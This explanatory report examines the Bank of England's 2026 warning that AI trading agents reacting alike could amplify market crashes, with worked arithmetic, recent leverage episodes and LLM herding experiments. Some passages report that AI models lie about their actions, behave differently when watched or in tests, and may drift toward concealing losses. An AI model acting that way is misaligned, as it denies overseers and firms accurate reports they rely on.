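# The Bank of England's warning about AI trading agents

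## What Breeden said in June 2026

On 30 June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a speech about artificial intelligence (AI) at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. In *Agents of change* (2026), she warned that AI agents trading in financial markets could worsen price swings in a crisis if they reacted to events in the same way. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Breeden also questioned whether financial rules that predate such systems would remain sufficient. The speech covers trading in six short paragraphs, between a longer passage on cyber attacks and another on payments.

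The Bank of England is the UK's central bank. It sets interest rates and supervises banks, insurers and the clearing houses that guarantee trades between buyers and sellers. Breeden sits on its Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which identifies and acts on risks to the UK financial system as a whole. The FPC can order regulators to use certain tools, most of which apply to banks and mortgage lending. It can make recommendations on other matters. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets and how firms treat customers, must follow recommendations made to it or explain why it will not.

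The London Stock Exchange runs its own trading halts under rules that the FCA enforces, and neither Breeden nor the FPC can halt trading there. The Bank has not settled how far the FPC should intervene in markets. In the Bank of England's *FSR press conference transcript July 2026* (2026), an official described a debate over whether to deal with market leverage, meaning trading with borrowed money, through measures in the markets themselves or in the banks that ultimately fund them. The official said there was more work to do. A speech by a deputy governor therefore signals what the Bank is thinking about but doesn't bind trading firms.

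### The terms, in one example

Investment funds have long used algorithmic trading, in which a computer program decides on or places orders. Most of these programs follow fixed rules or use narrow statistical models. Suppose a fund holds shares in a supermarket chain, and the chain announces that profits will be lower than expected. The fund's program might sell 10,000 shares whenever the price drops 5% in a day, whatever the reason.

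An AI agent could work from a much looser instruction, such as keeping the fund's losses for the month below 3%. It could read the announcement, check how rival chains are doing, decide to sell half the holding, place the orders and change its plan as prices move. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text, but the idea of a machine that chooses its own strategy is older. In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, then a member of the FPC, asked whether neural networks, the technology behind LLMs, could become "deep trading agents", meaning systems that select and execute trading strategies. He concluded that such systems were possible in theory.

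Now suppose that thirty funds hold the supermarket's shares and all thirty agents sell within a minute. This is correlated trading, which means many traders buying or selling the same things at the same time, for whatever reason. Each agent may have read the same announcement and drawn the same sensible conclusion. Herding in the strict sense means ignoring one's own information to follow others. An agent would be herding if its own analysis favoured keeping the shares but it sold because the other twenty-nine were selling. Regulators often use "herding" for any correlated trading. In the speech, Breeden moves between the two ideas. She discusses agents that respond similarly to the same triggers, then refers to research on "herding behaviour" a few lines later.

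How far the price falls depends on liquidity, which is how easily traders can buy or sell an asset without moving its price much. On a quiet day, there may be enough buyers that a fund selling 100,000 shares pushes the price only from £2.00 to £1.99. If there are thirty sellers at once and buyers have pulled back to see what happens, the same sale might push the price to £1.80. That fall could push other funds past their own loss limits, and their agents would then sell too. In this way, similar reactions can amplify volatility, the size of price swings.

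A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading in one asset or a whole market when prices move too far. An exchange might stop trading in the supermarket's shares for a few minutes after a 10% fall, which gives people time to read the announcement. A kill switch is a control, usually belonging to a single firm, that cancels a trading system's orders and stops it trading. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, a report on the 2024 speech, Hall held that every trading algorithm must have a kill switch, internal stop limits and human oversight. Breeden used the term "kill switch" more broadly, for a control that could stop trading across a whole market.

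### The trading passage, claim by claim

Breeden began by saying that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. She cited a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, of how practitioners see AI being used in markets. The review is reasonable evidence of what firms are doing, but it is the industry's own account, not a count of orders that agents have placed.

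She then said that this "could change quickly". Figures she gave earlier in the speech support this. The length of software task that the latest models could complete was doubling roughly every seven months in 2019 and roughly every four months in 2024. She said that advances in the spring of 2026 in models that find cyber vulnerabilities suggested the pace might be faster still.

These figures measure what models can do, not how willing trading firms are to let them place orders with the firms' money. Breeden listed capability, "diffusion" (the spread of adoption across sectors and tasks), the supply of computing power and the financing of investment as separate influences on the transition. She made a good case that agents able to trade will exist soon, if they do not already, but left open how soon firms will use them.

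Breeden warned that if AI agents respond alike to the same prompts or triggers, they "could amplify volatility in stress". She gave no estimate of how likely this was, and she cited no study in that sentence in which agents had responded alike. Its only footnote is about agents' objectives. The Bank was still treating the claim as a hypothesis, and Breeden said it was investigating which features of an agent's design might produce herding. It was doing this through Project Logos, a simulated market for LLM agents, with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own.

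Breeden thought the danger would be greater if agents' objectives "drift from original goals or public policy objectives". She presented this as a case of misalignment, in which an AI system acts on aims other than those its developers or users intended. Her phrase covers two different problems. An agent has drifted from its original goal if it was told to limit a fund's losses and begins to conceal them instead. But an agent that dumps the fund's shares into a falling market has done what the fund wanted, even if the sale makes a crisis worse for everyone else, as sales by human traders always could. Better control over agents' goals would stop them from concealing losses but might not prevent such sales.

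Breeden concluded that central banks, which have mostly asked whether each firm can use its models well, would now also have to ask whether the financial system can "observe and contain" what those models do together. The Bank already runs stress simulations in several rounds, in which market participants learn of one another's actions and respond, and Breeden wanted AI to change how it runs them. She also suggested that central banks could use agents in their own monitoring, perhaps with a "digital twin" of the financial system for testing bad scenarios.

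The same research, she said, could explore three mitigants:

- whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough;
- whether an agent's objective function, the measure of success it works to maximise, could include public policy aims;
- whether markets need guardrails comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches.

Each of these is a question for research. Breeden did not propose that anyone adopt them, and she gave no timetable for deciding.

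### How the press reported it

Much of the coverage focused on the word "meltdown". Breeden used it once, when describing guardrails that would limit or stop trading "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) made this the main warning and said the meltdown would come from agents acting identically, not irrationally. That merges two separate points, since Breeden linked similar reactions to higher volatility and meltdown to faulty models. Agents can react alike without being faulty, as in the example of the thirty funds selling on bad news.

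The Next Web also attributed to Breeden an argument that agents trained in similar ways on similar data would move in lockstep, but her published text does not include it. The article was more careful about policy, noting that she had proposed no specific rules.

Breeden asked whether a kill switch was needed, but reports differed in how strongly they put this. Computer Weekly's headline, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026), accurately used "explores". AGCC's *Market watch Bank of England issues market maltdown warning over AI*, a chamber of commerce's digest of a report in The Times, overstated her position by saying that she had "called for" a kill switch and urged its introduction.

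Seers focused on regulation in the Reuters article *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. Seers read the speech as a sign that the UK needed "bespoke AI regulation", and as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were enough. Breeden's own wording was milder. She said authorities "must keep asking" whether "technology-agnostic" frameworks remain sufficient, and that more sophisticated governance and accountability "may be needed". Technology-agnostic, or technology-neutral, rules set required outcomes whatever technology a firm uses.

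Breeden's most quoted line in June was that the frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", but she had used almost the same words in a Hong Kong speech in October 2024, according to *New winds blowing*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May. At that time Breeden (2024), in *Engaging with the machine*, saw no need yet to change the technology-neutral approach. By June 2026 she was adding that relying on a "human in the loop", a person who checks what the system does, was unlikely to be realistic for every action an agent takes. Seers was right to notice a shift, but Breeden had moved only as far as suggesting that change might be needed, which was well short of a decision to write new rules.

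### Cyber attacks, payments and the teenagers remark

Breeden's "most proximate" concern was cyber attack. Central Banking's *Agentic AI's 'step change' poses systemic cyber risks* and the summary in MLex's *Regulators should check whether current rules are fit for AI* (2026) reflected this better than the general press did, giving cyber risk the same prominence she had. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had found a step change in agents' cyber capabilities. Defenders can use such tools to find and fix weaknesses, but attackers can use them to work out the flaw behind a published fix and strike firms that have been slow to install it. Breeden wanted authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than before. She asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions in an emergency, as under a Ukrainian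 programme launched in 2022, and whether key firms should be able to rebuild their core systems from scratch.

On payments, she said that shoppers and merchants had so far used agents mainly for recommendations, and people still completed the purchase themselves. Technology and payment companies were working to automate that last step, so that a person could tell an agent to refill the fridge and leave it to pay. Regulators and industry would then have to settle how customers consent to a series of purchases, and who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing or a fraudster exploits it. Her remark about frameworks not built for autonomous agents comes directly after this passage and applies to both commerce and trading, so coverage that presented it as being only about trading rules was too narrow.

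Answering questions afterwards, Breeden compared AI models to teenagers, saying that they lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. She added that regulators need a human to take responsibility for the model. The remark appears in *英国央行官员称AI模型犹如会说谎的青少年，智能体兴起或引发市场崩盘*, from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), and in *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, from the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞). The two reports give her words in nearly identical Chinese, so they probably share one original and count as a single source.

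The comparison fits the prepared text, where Breeden cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. The demand for a responsible human is also consistent with her doubts about a human in the loop. A manager can answer for an agent's trades without approving each one, as the head of a trading desk does for its traders.

The FPC took up the same concern in its November 2026 assessment, where it examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

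### Where opinions divide

The Bank argues that agents acting alike could deepen a crisis, that authorities should study this before it happens, and that some rules may have to change. An opposing view is that AI agents would steady markets, because they may be less prone than people to panic or to copy one another. Others accept the risk but think existing rules are adequate, since firms already answer for the systems they trade with. Parliament's Treasury Committee has instead criticised the Bank for doing too little, describing its approach to AI as "wait-and-see". Breeden rejected that description on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), and Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations. Much of the disagreement is over questions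 that evidence can help answer: whether agents trade alike when researchers put them in a market together, how much trading they do today, and how likely they are to pursue aims that nobody gave them. The case for new rules also depends on whether a trading halt would contain a crash that agents had worsened, and whether anyone is already legally responsible for a trade that no person approved.

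## Why the Bank fears agents that act alike

Breeden's warning about trading condensed an argument that the FPC had published more than a year earlier. In April 2025 the committee set out how AI might affect the financial system in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). One of its worries was that firms relying on AI to trade would hold similar positions, then act in similar ways under stress and make the original shock worse. It thought this could happen if many firms used the same few open-source or bought-in models, drew on the same data, or arrived at similar designs.

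Each of those firms might be managing its own risks well, yet have little reason to consider the damage its sales do to others. The FPC called such firms "outcome agnostic from a system perspective". Herding and market concentration were also the top concerns when the International Monetary Fund asked people in and around the industry what could go wrong as generative AI spread through capital markets.

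The committee also drew on Hall's suggestion in his 2024 speech that a market of autonomous AI traders might absorb news better than a human one but cope worse with shocks. It considered the possible benefits. Faster use of new information could make markets more efficient and raise returns for savers. Firms that had borrowed to invest might use AI to manage their risks better, leaving fewer of them unprepared when prices fell. The FPC also cited the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, which said that investment managers could tailor portfolios more closely to each client, making holdings less alike. The committee did not say which effects would be stronger, and it called the practical implications uncertain.

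Its warning was stronger by the following spring. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the FPC expected the risks from AI to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

### From a shared model to a forced sale

In its strongest form, the Bank's argument is that agents sharing a model, data, prompts or risk limits make similar decisions and send orders in the same direction. If they sell when few buyers are around, the price falls further than it otherwise would. That fall forces investors who have borrowed to sell, and their sales push the price down again. Each of these steps happens only under certain conditions.

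For the first link, the agents must share the part that decides the trade. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies and divided a trading agent into components that take in market information, store memory, reason and place orders, with risk controls such as stop-loss limits around them. Agents could be alike in any of these components or controls. Two funds might buy the same news feed, build on the same LLM or copy the same prompt. Or they might share only an instruction to sell after a 5% fall, which would be enough to make them sell together in a falling market.

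Agents will make similar decisions only if their similarities outweigh their differences. A pension fund's agent and a day trader's agent could run on the same LLM, read the same profit warning and sensibly respond in opposite ways, because the fund is investing over thirty years and the trader only until the market closes.

Their decisions must then lead them all to buy, or all to sell, at about the same time. A fund can sell only what it holds, unless it borrows shares to bet against them. Shared holdings therefore matter as much as shared reasoning, which is why the FPC worried about the positions firms build up in calm periods as well as how they react in a crisis.

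On most days there are plenty of buyers, so the chain continues only if they become scarce or unwilling. The Bank examined this in 2024 in its system-wide exploratory scenario, an exercise exploring how a severe shock would spread through banks and other financial firms. Robinson, in *Geopolitical Threats See Greater Risks To Outlook*, reported the Bank's warning that the market for sterling corporate bonds could face "a jump to illiquidity". Banks would be reluctant to take on risk just as pension funds were selling quickly to raise cash. A hypothetical shock is weaker evidence than a real crash, but the exercise did not depend on anyone using AI.

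The forced sales happen only when funds have borrowed. Suppose a fund has £10 million of its own money and its lenders let it borrow up to nine times that amount. It borrows £90 million and buys £100 million of gilts, which are UK government bonds. If gilts fall by 1%, the fund loses £1 million and has £9 million of its own left. Its lenders will now let it owe only £81 million, so it must sell £9 million of gilts, about 9% of its holding, whatever its manager thinks they are worth.

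Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025) reported that hedge funds had borrowed nearly £100 billion against gilts in November 2025, the highest on record. A small number of mostly US-managed funds accounted for most of this borrowing, and they relied on renewing their loans very often. If lenders stopped renewing, the funds might have to sell their gilts quickly. Those sales could lead to what the Bank, quoted in City AM's *Growing threats to UK financial stability*, called "a feedback loop of further forced selling".

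The Bank's argument has force because the borrowing and thin markets at the end of the chain already exist, so AI agents would only have to start it. That first step has the least evidence behind it. Firms that build their own models have at least one fewer thing in common, and the Bank noted in the same April 2025 report that high-frequency traders and hedge funds using systematic strategies tended to develop theirs in-house. It also noted that no single technique generally beat the others.

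### How much similarity matters

Simple statistics show why even mild similarity would be a concern. Suppose 100 agents each place one order a minute. Purchases count as positive and sales as negative, and each agent's orders average zero over time, with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of £1 million. The price responds to the net order, the sum of all 100.

If the agents decide independently, most of their purchases and sales cancel out. The net order has a standard deviation of only £10 million, although the agents could move £100 million if they all acted as one. Correlation, written r, measures how closely two agents' orders move together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect agreement. For N agents whose orders each have variance s² (the standard deviation squared), and with the same correlation between every pair:

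**variance of the net order = N · s² · (1 + (N − 1) · r)**

The formula adds up each agent's variance and a term for each ordered pair of agents. With 100 agents, there are 100 variances and 9,900 pair terms, so even a small correlation across the pairs can outweigh the agents' own variances combined.

| Correlation between agents (r) | Standard deviation of the net order | Equivalent number of independent agents |
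|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10 million | 100 |
| 0.1 | £33 million | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | £46 million | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | £55 million | 3.3 |
| 1 | £100 million | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.3, two agents would still disagree much of the time, and someone watching them might not notice that they had anything in common. Yet the 100 agents are equivalent to only about 3.3 independent ones, so the market is as lopsided as if about three independent traders each placed orders about thirty times as large. Even a thousand or a million agents with the same correlation would still be equivalent to only about 3.3 independent ones.

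The formula treats all agents as equally large and every pair as equally similar, but a real market would have clusters of agents that share a supplier. It holds the correlation fixed, although the Bank fears that agents would become more alike under stress. It also leaves out everyone else in the market and assumes that nobody responds to the price. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration.

The comparison with zero correlation also overstates the effect, because the traders whom agents would replace are not independent. Human fund managers read the same news, and many existing algorithms follow the same trends. If the correlation among these traders were already 0.2, a move to 0.3 would raise the standard deviation from £46 million to £55 million, an increase of about a fifth. That would still matter in a crisis, but it is much smaller than the rise from £10 million. The added risk depends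 on how much more alike agents are than the people and programs they replace, and researchers can try to measure part of that difference by putting agents in simulated markets.

### How a fall feeds on itself

The second half of the chain has its own arithmetic. Suppose that every 1% fall in the price triggers sales that cut it by a further k%. Bad news takes 2% off the price. The sales that follow take off 2k%, the sales that follow those take off 2k²%, and so on. Adding up all the rounds gives:

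**total fall = 2 + 2k + 2k² + … = 2 / (1 − k) %**

If k is 0.5, the rounds are 2%, 1%, 0.5% and so on, and the total fall is 4%. If k is 0.8, each round is 80% as large as the one before, and the total is 10%. If k is 1 or more, the rounds never shrink, and the fall has no limit in the model.

The total fall grows faster as k rises. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the fall from 4% to 5%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it from 10% to 20%. Borrowing can therefore increase, or the number of buyers shrink, for a long time with little apparent effect before a small further change makes the fall much larger.

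k depends on how much investors must sell after a 1% fall in the price, and on how much selling it takes to move the price by 1%. If there were 100 funds like the one with £10 million of its own money, a 1% fall would force each to sell £9 million of gilts, or £900 million in all. If it takes £1.8 billion of sales to move the price by 1%, k is 0.5. If buyers then become nervous and £900 million is enough to move the price by 1%, k rises to 1, even though the funds' debts haven't changed.

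AI agents could make the fall in prices larger in two ways. If they all sold on the same bad news, the first fall might be 3% or 4% instead of 2%. If they also sold in response to falling prices, or stopped buying when markets became volatile, they would raise k. The second effect is more dangerous because a higher k amplifies every shock, including those unrelated to AI.

Like the formula for similarity, this one is simplified. It keeps k constant, but in practice k falls as funds have fewer gilts left to sell and rises when buyers become frightened. It adds percentages instead of compounding them, which is harmless for small falls but misleading for large ones. It also leaves out bargain hunters, trading halts and a central bank ready to buy. A result of "no limit" means that something outside the model would have to stop the fall, not that the price is forecast to reach zero.

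### Amplification without AI agents

This process occurred in markets several times in 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on 26 November, described a sharp fall in the shares of AI-related companies after the US midterm elections. Investors were reassessing how much AI companies would invest, how fast and at what cost. Some hedge funds then sold holdings to reduce their borrowing, which amplified the fall.

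The FPC's other example was South Korea, where the sellers were leveraged exchange-traded funds (ETFs). An ETF is a fund whose own shares trade on an exchange, and a leveraged one promises a multiple of an asset's daily return. To keep that promise, it has to buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. If investors put £100 million into an ETF that promises double a share's daily return, the fund takes on £200 million of exposure. If the share then falls by 10%, the exposure shrinks to £180 million and the investors' money to £80 million. Double £80 million is £160 million, so the fund must sell £20 million of exposure on a day when the price is already falling.

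The Record does not say which Korean falls the committee meant, but a crash in late July fits the description. 张 reported in *韩国央行警告：挂钩芯片股的海外衍生品激增，正在放大本土市场波动* that the KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, fell by more than 10% on 28 July and by nearly 6% on 29 July. Brokers closed at least 350,000 accounts that had traded with borrowed money. The country's central bank attributed the year's volatility to the dominance of chip makers in the index, foreign investors rebalancing their portfolios, and the build-up and unwinding of domestic borrowing. It said overseas hedge funds had made the July fall worse and named Situational Awareness, a US fund that specialises in AI companies and had reportedly borrowed heavily to invest in memory-chip makers.

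The index lost more than 20% in 48 hours, then rose 25% from its low and ended the week roughly where it began, according to a Deutsche Bank analysis summarised by 华尔街见闻. The analysts thought it a mistake to treat the episode as noise. Near the bottom, brokers had sold the holdings of many investors who had borrowed to trade, so those investors missed the recovery. The analysts pointed to the April launch of leveraged ETFs tracking single companies, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, as a trigger. Retail investors had used these funds to multiply their bets on two shares that were already very widely held.

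Milder versions occurred in government bond markets. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, found that hedge funds cutting their borrowing had amplified moves in gilts after the conflict in the Middle East began. The November Record cited market intelligence that similar selling had contributed to a rise in French government borrowing costs.

These episodes are good evidence for the second half of the Bank's chain. Borrowers and funds with fixed rules sell into falling markets and make the falls larger. The Korean ETFs are an especially close parallel to the AI agents the Bank fears, because funds that all follow the same rebalancing rule are about as correlated as traders can be. A simple published formula was enough to make them trade alike.

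The process also stopped in each of these episodes. The Bank of England judged that spillovers to other markets had been limited each time, and that gilt markets had worked well. In July it had attributed the gilt market's performance partly to the resilience that pension-related investment funds and money market funds had built up in recent years. It has not published an estimate of how much smaller the falls would have been without the forced selling, so nobody can calculate k from these episodes.

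They also show little about AI as a trader. Investors were betting on AI through the shares of chip makers and technology companies. The FPC attributed the amplification to borrowing and rebalancing, and at the same meeting judged that the use of AI agents in systemically important functions still appeared limited.

Much of the Bank's recent concern has therefore been about debt. In July the Bank of England (2026) published opening remarks that described record balances at prime brokers, the parts of banks that lend to hedge funds, and rapid growth in leveraged ETFs holding AI-related shares. In September Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, warned the G20 group of large economies that such funds could worsen a sell-off, according to IBTimes UK's *Andrew Bailey Warns G20 That Retail Investors Buying Leveraged ETFs Could Worsen* (2026). Limits on borrowing would lower k whether the first sellers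 were people, fixed programs or AI agents. The FPC had said in April 2025 that its existing work on borrowing by hedge funds and similar firms might need to change if AI made trading markedly more correlated.

### What AI agents would add

If debt and fixed rules can do this much without AI, the case for worrying about AI agents in particular depends on what they would change. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in February 2025 that "speed, automaticity and ubiquity" could create new risks on a wide scale, The National (2025) reported. Breeden likewise expected the financial system to operate more autonomously, "at scale and speed".

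Trading was already fast before LLMs. High-frequency algorithms place orders in far less than a second, and a US market crash in 2010 lasted minutes. Agents would speed up slower decisions, the ones that now wait for an analyst to read a document or a committee to meet. A fund's decision to abandon a whole industry might take days now and minutes with an agent.

In the feedback model, speed doesn't change the total fall, but it matters in practice because buyers need time to arrive. When k is 0.8, a 2% shock eventually becomes a 10% fall. If each round of selling takes a day and bargain hunters arrive after two days, they stop the fall at about 4.9%. If each round takes a minute, the price drops by 9.9% within twenty minutes, before the bargain hunters arrive. This assumes that sellers speed up more than buyers. Agents that looked for bargains as quickly as others sold would remove the problem.

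In November 2026 the FPC judged that even agents acting exactly as their users intended could, by responding alike, speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and authorities less time to react. Barr also warned that month that legitimate agents working for ordinary customers could speed up bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards, as Reuters reported in *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026).

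Those customers are also why scale might matter. Many people with a pension or a savings account do nothing in a market crash, because they are busy or don't notice, and their inertia steadies the market. If each of them had an agent that checked prices all day, some of that inertia could disappear. For now the effect would be small. If agents account for 2% of trading in a share, the other 98% can absorb their orders even if all the agents sell at once. At 40%, those orders would be harder to absorb, so the danger depends on adoption as much as on how alike the agents are.

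Shared suppliers are the most distinctive new factor. A company that supplies an LLM to many funds can change how their agents behave almost overnight by releasing an update. No single company has that much influence over human traders, even though they share habits and textbooks. Barr's concern was about traders using a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reported that the European Central Bank (ECB) went further, finding that institutions using the same AI technology could face shared risks even when they used it for different tasks.

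Shared models might also matter most in a crash. In April 2025 the FPC noted that AI models may struggle with events unlike anything in their training data, and that neural networks can then behave unexpectedly. Two funds may have adapted the same LLM quite differently for ordinary trading, but neither will have had many examples of rare, severe crashes to adapt it with. In a crash, both agents might therefore fall back on the original model's behaviour. This is a plausible guess, but nobody has yet seen it happen in a real market.

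A shared supplier could also drain liquidity without any agent deciding to sell. If its service failed while markets were volatile, every agent that relied on it would stop at once, including those that had been buying. The FPC's November Record cited recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as examples of one provider's failure affecting many firms, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned about heavy reliance on "a small cluster of third-party providers". However, the FPC had observed in 2025 that widely available open-source models could make the AI market less concentrated. These models would help less if most firms chose the same one.

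A firm would find this kind of similarity hard to detect by itself. It can test its own agent against past crises and correctly conclude that selling was the prudent choice each time, without learning that forty competitors ran the same tests on the same model and concluded the same. From 18 March 2027, UK authorities will require regulated firms to report the outside suppliers they materially depend on. These reports should show where many firms rely on one company, but they will not show whether the firms' agents trade alike. The mostly US-managed hedge funds that borrow against gilts may not have to report at all.

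## Why AI agents might steady markets instead

The case for AI agents as a steadying influence starts with the bubbles and crashes that people have caused for centuries without AI. Investors buy shares they think are overpriced because others are getting rich from them, then sell in a panic at prices they know are low. Fund managers may follow the crowd to protect their careers, because a mistake is easier to excuse when everyone else made it too.

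An AI agent has no career or savings to protect. If it values the supermarket's shares at £2.00, it sells when excitement pushes the price to £2.50 and buys when panic pushes the price to £1.60. Either trade moves the price back towards £2.00. Enough agents like this would lower k, the further fall that each 1% fall in the price sets off. If their purchases cut k from 0.8 to 0.6, a 2% shock would cause a total fall of 5% instead of 10%.

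Agents that relied on their own research might also disagree more often than people do, so sellers could find buyers. In her November 2025 speech *A Policymaker's View of Financial Stability*, US Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said that generative AI could improve on existing trading algorithms if more flexible models adjusted in ways that steadied prices (Cook, 2025). She saw early evidence of both stabilising and destabilising effects.

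Some of that evidence comes from laboratory markets. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) gave 15 LLMs a price-forecasting game in which human groups had produced bubbles in five of six sessions. Groups made up entirely of GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near the asset's true value. Five of the other models formed bubbles at least some of the time.

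### The herding game

The best-known evidence that AI agents might steady markets comes from a test of whether LLM agents copy other traders. In February 2025, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve warned that the popularity of generative AI could lead to "herding behaviour" and more volatile markets (Fitzgerald, 2025, *Top Fed official says AI’s short-term potential is overhyped*). Seven months later, two Fed economists writing in a personal capacity, Hansen and Lee (2025), published an experiment on this question in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They put LLMs through a trading game that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009.

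Eight traders take turns to buy one unit of an asset, sell one, or do nothing. The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and nobody learns which until the end. Each trader gets a private signal, either white, which means the asset is worth 100 with 70% probability, or blue, which means it is worth 0 with 70% probability. Everyone can see the earlier trades and the current price, which starts at 50. A computer sets the price as market maker, raising it after a purchase and lowering it after a sale.

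Before seeing a signal, each trader must say what they would do if it is white and if it is blue. A trader who would buy on white and sell on blue is using the signal. One who would buy on either colour because most earlier traders bought is herding, and one who would sell on either colour after those purchases is a contrarian.

Cipriani and Guarino ran two versions of their experiment. In the first, the market maker knows that every trader has a real signal, so it moves the price sharply after each trade. In the second, it thinks there is only a 15% chance that there is any news about the asset. Without news, the asset would be worth 50 and the trades would be random, so the market maker moves the price slowly. But anyone who receives a signal knows that the news is real.

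### One round with numbers

Suppose the first two traders buy, and the third has a blue signal. To decide, the third trader can work out the odds that the asset is worth 100 rather than 0. The odds start at 1, since both values are equally likely. Each white signal multiplies them by 7/3 and each blue signal by 3/7, and the odds then give an expected value:

**expected value = 100 × odds / (1 + odds)**

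In the fast-price version, two purchases reveal two white signals. The odds rise to 7/3 × 7/3 = 5.4, and the market maker raises the price from 50 to 70 and then 84. The third trader's blue signal cancels one of the whites, which leaves odds of 7/3 and a value of 70, below the price, so the trader should sell. With a white signal, the value would be 93, and the trader should buy. Because the price already reflects what earlier traders knew, a trader should always follow their own signal.

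In the slow-price version, the market maker multiplies its odds by only 1.17 after each purchase, so the price rises from 50 to 54 and then 58. The third trader knows that the earlier buyers were very probably acting on real signals and therefore multiplies the odds by 2.26 for each purchase. Two purchases and a blue signal give odds of 2.26 × 2.26 × 3/7 = 2.2, which imply a value of 69. That is well above the price of 58, so the trader can expect to profit by herding, which here means buying despite having bad news.

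In a revised version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) described a similar position from the experiment. The trades so far were buy, buy, sell, no trade, buy, buy, and the price was 62. One of the models, Claude 3.7, valued the asset at 30 if its signal was blue and planned to sell in that case, for an expected profit of about 32. It had left out the earlier trades. When those are included, the asset was worth 83 with a blue signal and 96 with a white one, so selling on blue would have lost about 21 on average.

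### What the agents did

Hansen and Lee tested four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. The table gives the average across the four.

| Share of decisions | Professionals, fast price | LLM agents, fast price | Professionals, slow price | LLM agents, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow it for one colour, no trade for the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
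| Same trade for either colour | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Herding (part of the row above) | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| No trade for either colour | 12% | under 1% | 17% | 0% |
| Trade against own signal | 3% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

No LLM agent herded in either version. This is good evidence that these models used their private information more consistently than professionals did, but weaker evidence that they would remove a major cause of instability, because the professionals seldom herded either. Hansen and Lee estimated the professionals' herding rates of 5% and 6% by simulation, because the 2009 results did not give the split. The professionals more often departed from their signals by refusing to trade or, when the price moved fast, by trading against the crowd.

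The models behind these averages also differed widely. In the fast-price version, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.5 in only 37%, mostly because Claude 3.5 often made no trade on one of the colours. All four models are now well behind the best available.

Hansen and Lee traced the absence of herding to how Claude 3.7 calculated the asset's value. In about 63% of their explanations, the models worked out this value from the signal alone, and in the slow-price version fewer than 10% of explanations mentioned the market trend or earlier trades. An agent that ignores other traders cannot follow them, but it may trade against them by accident. An agent that thinks a white signal makes the asset worth 70 will sell once the price passes 70, whichever signal it has. All of the LLM agents' same-trade decisions in the fast-price version were contrarian in this way.

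That habit would restrain a bubble but also hold back a justified rise. After two purchases the price is 84, and an agent with a white signal should value the asset at 93. If it sells because it ignores what the earlier buyers knew, it pushes the price further from that value.

### When following the crowd pays

In the slow-price version, herding was the best choice in 37% of the LLM agents' decisions, but they never chose it. Hansen and Lee changed the prompt to tell the agents when herding was optimal. The agents then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the game's currency.

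When Hansen and Lee told the models to act as professional traders who maximise their firm's profits, the results hardly changed. Hansen and Lee thought guidance on when to follow the crowd would be hard to reproduce outside a laboratory, where nobody can tell an agent exactly when the crowd is right. Firms would still have a reason to try, because an agent that ignored the crowd earned about a quarter as much as one that followed it at the right times. A firm that trained its agents on past profits might also teach them to herd unintentionally.

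Herding that is sensible for one trader can still harm the market, because it hides information. Suppose the asset is worthless but the first two traders both draw misleading white signals, which happens 9% of the time. They buy, and a third trader with a blue signal sensibly buys too. Other traders can't see that the third signal was blue, so they learn nothing about the asset from that purchase, and the next trader may buy for the same reason. In the game such a run is temporary, because the price gradually rises until traders do better by using their own signals again. By then, several traders may have bought a worthless asset because of two misleading signals.

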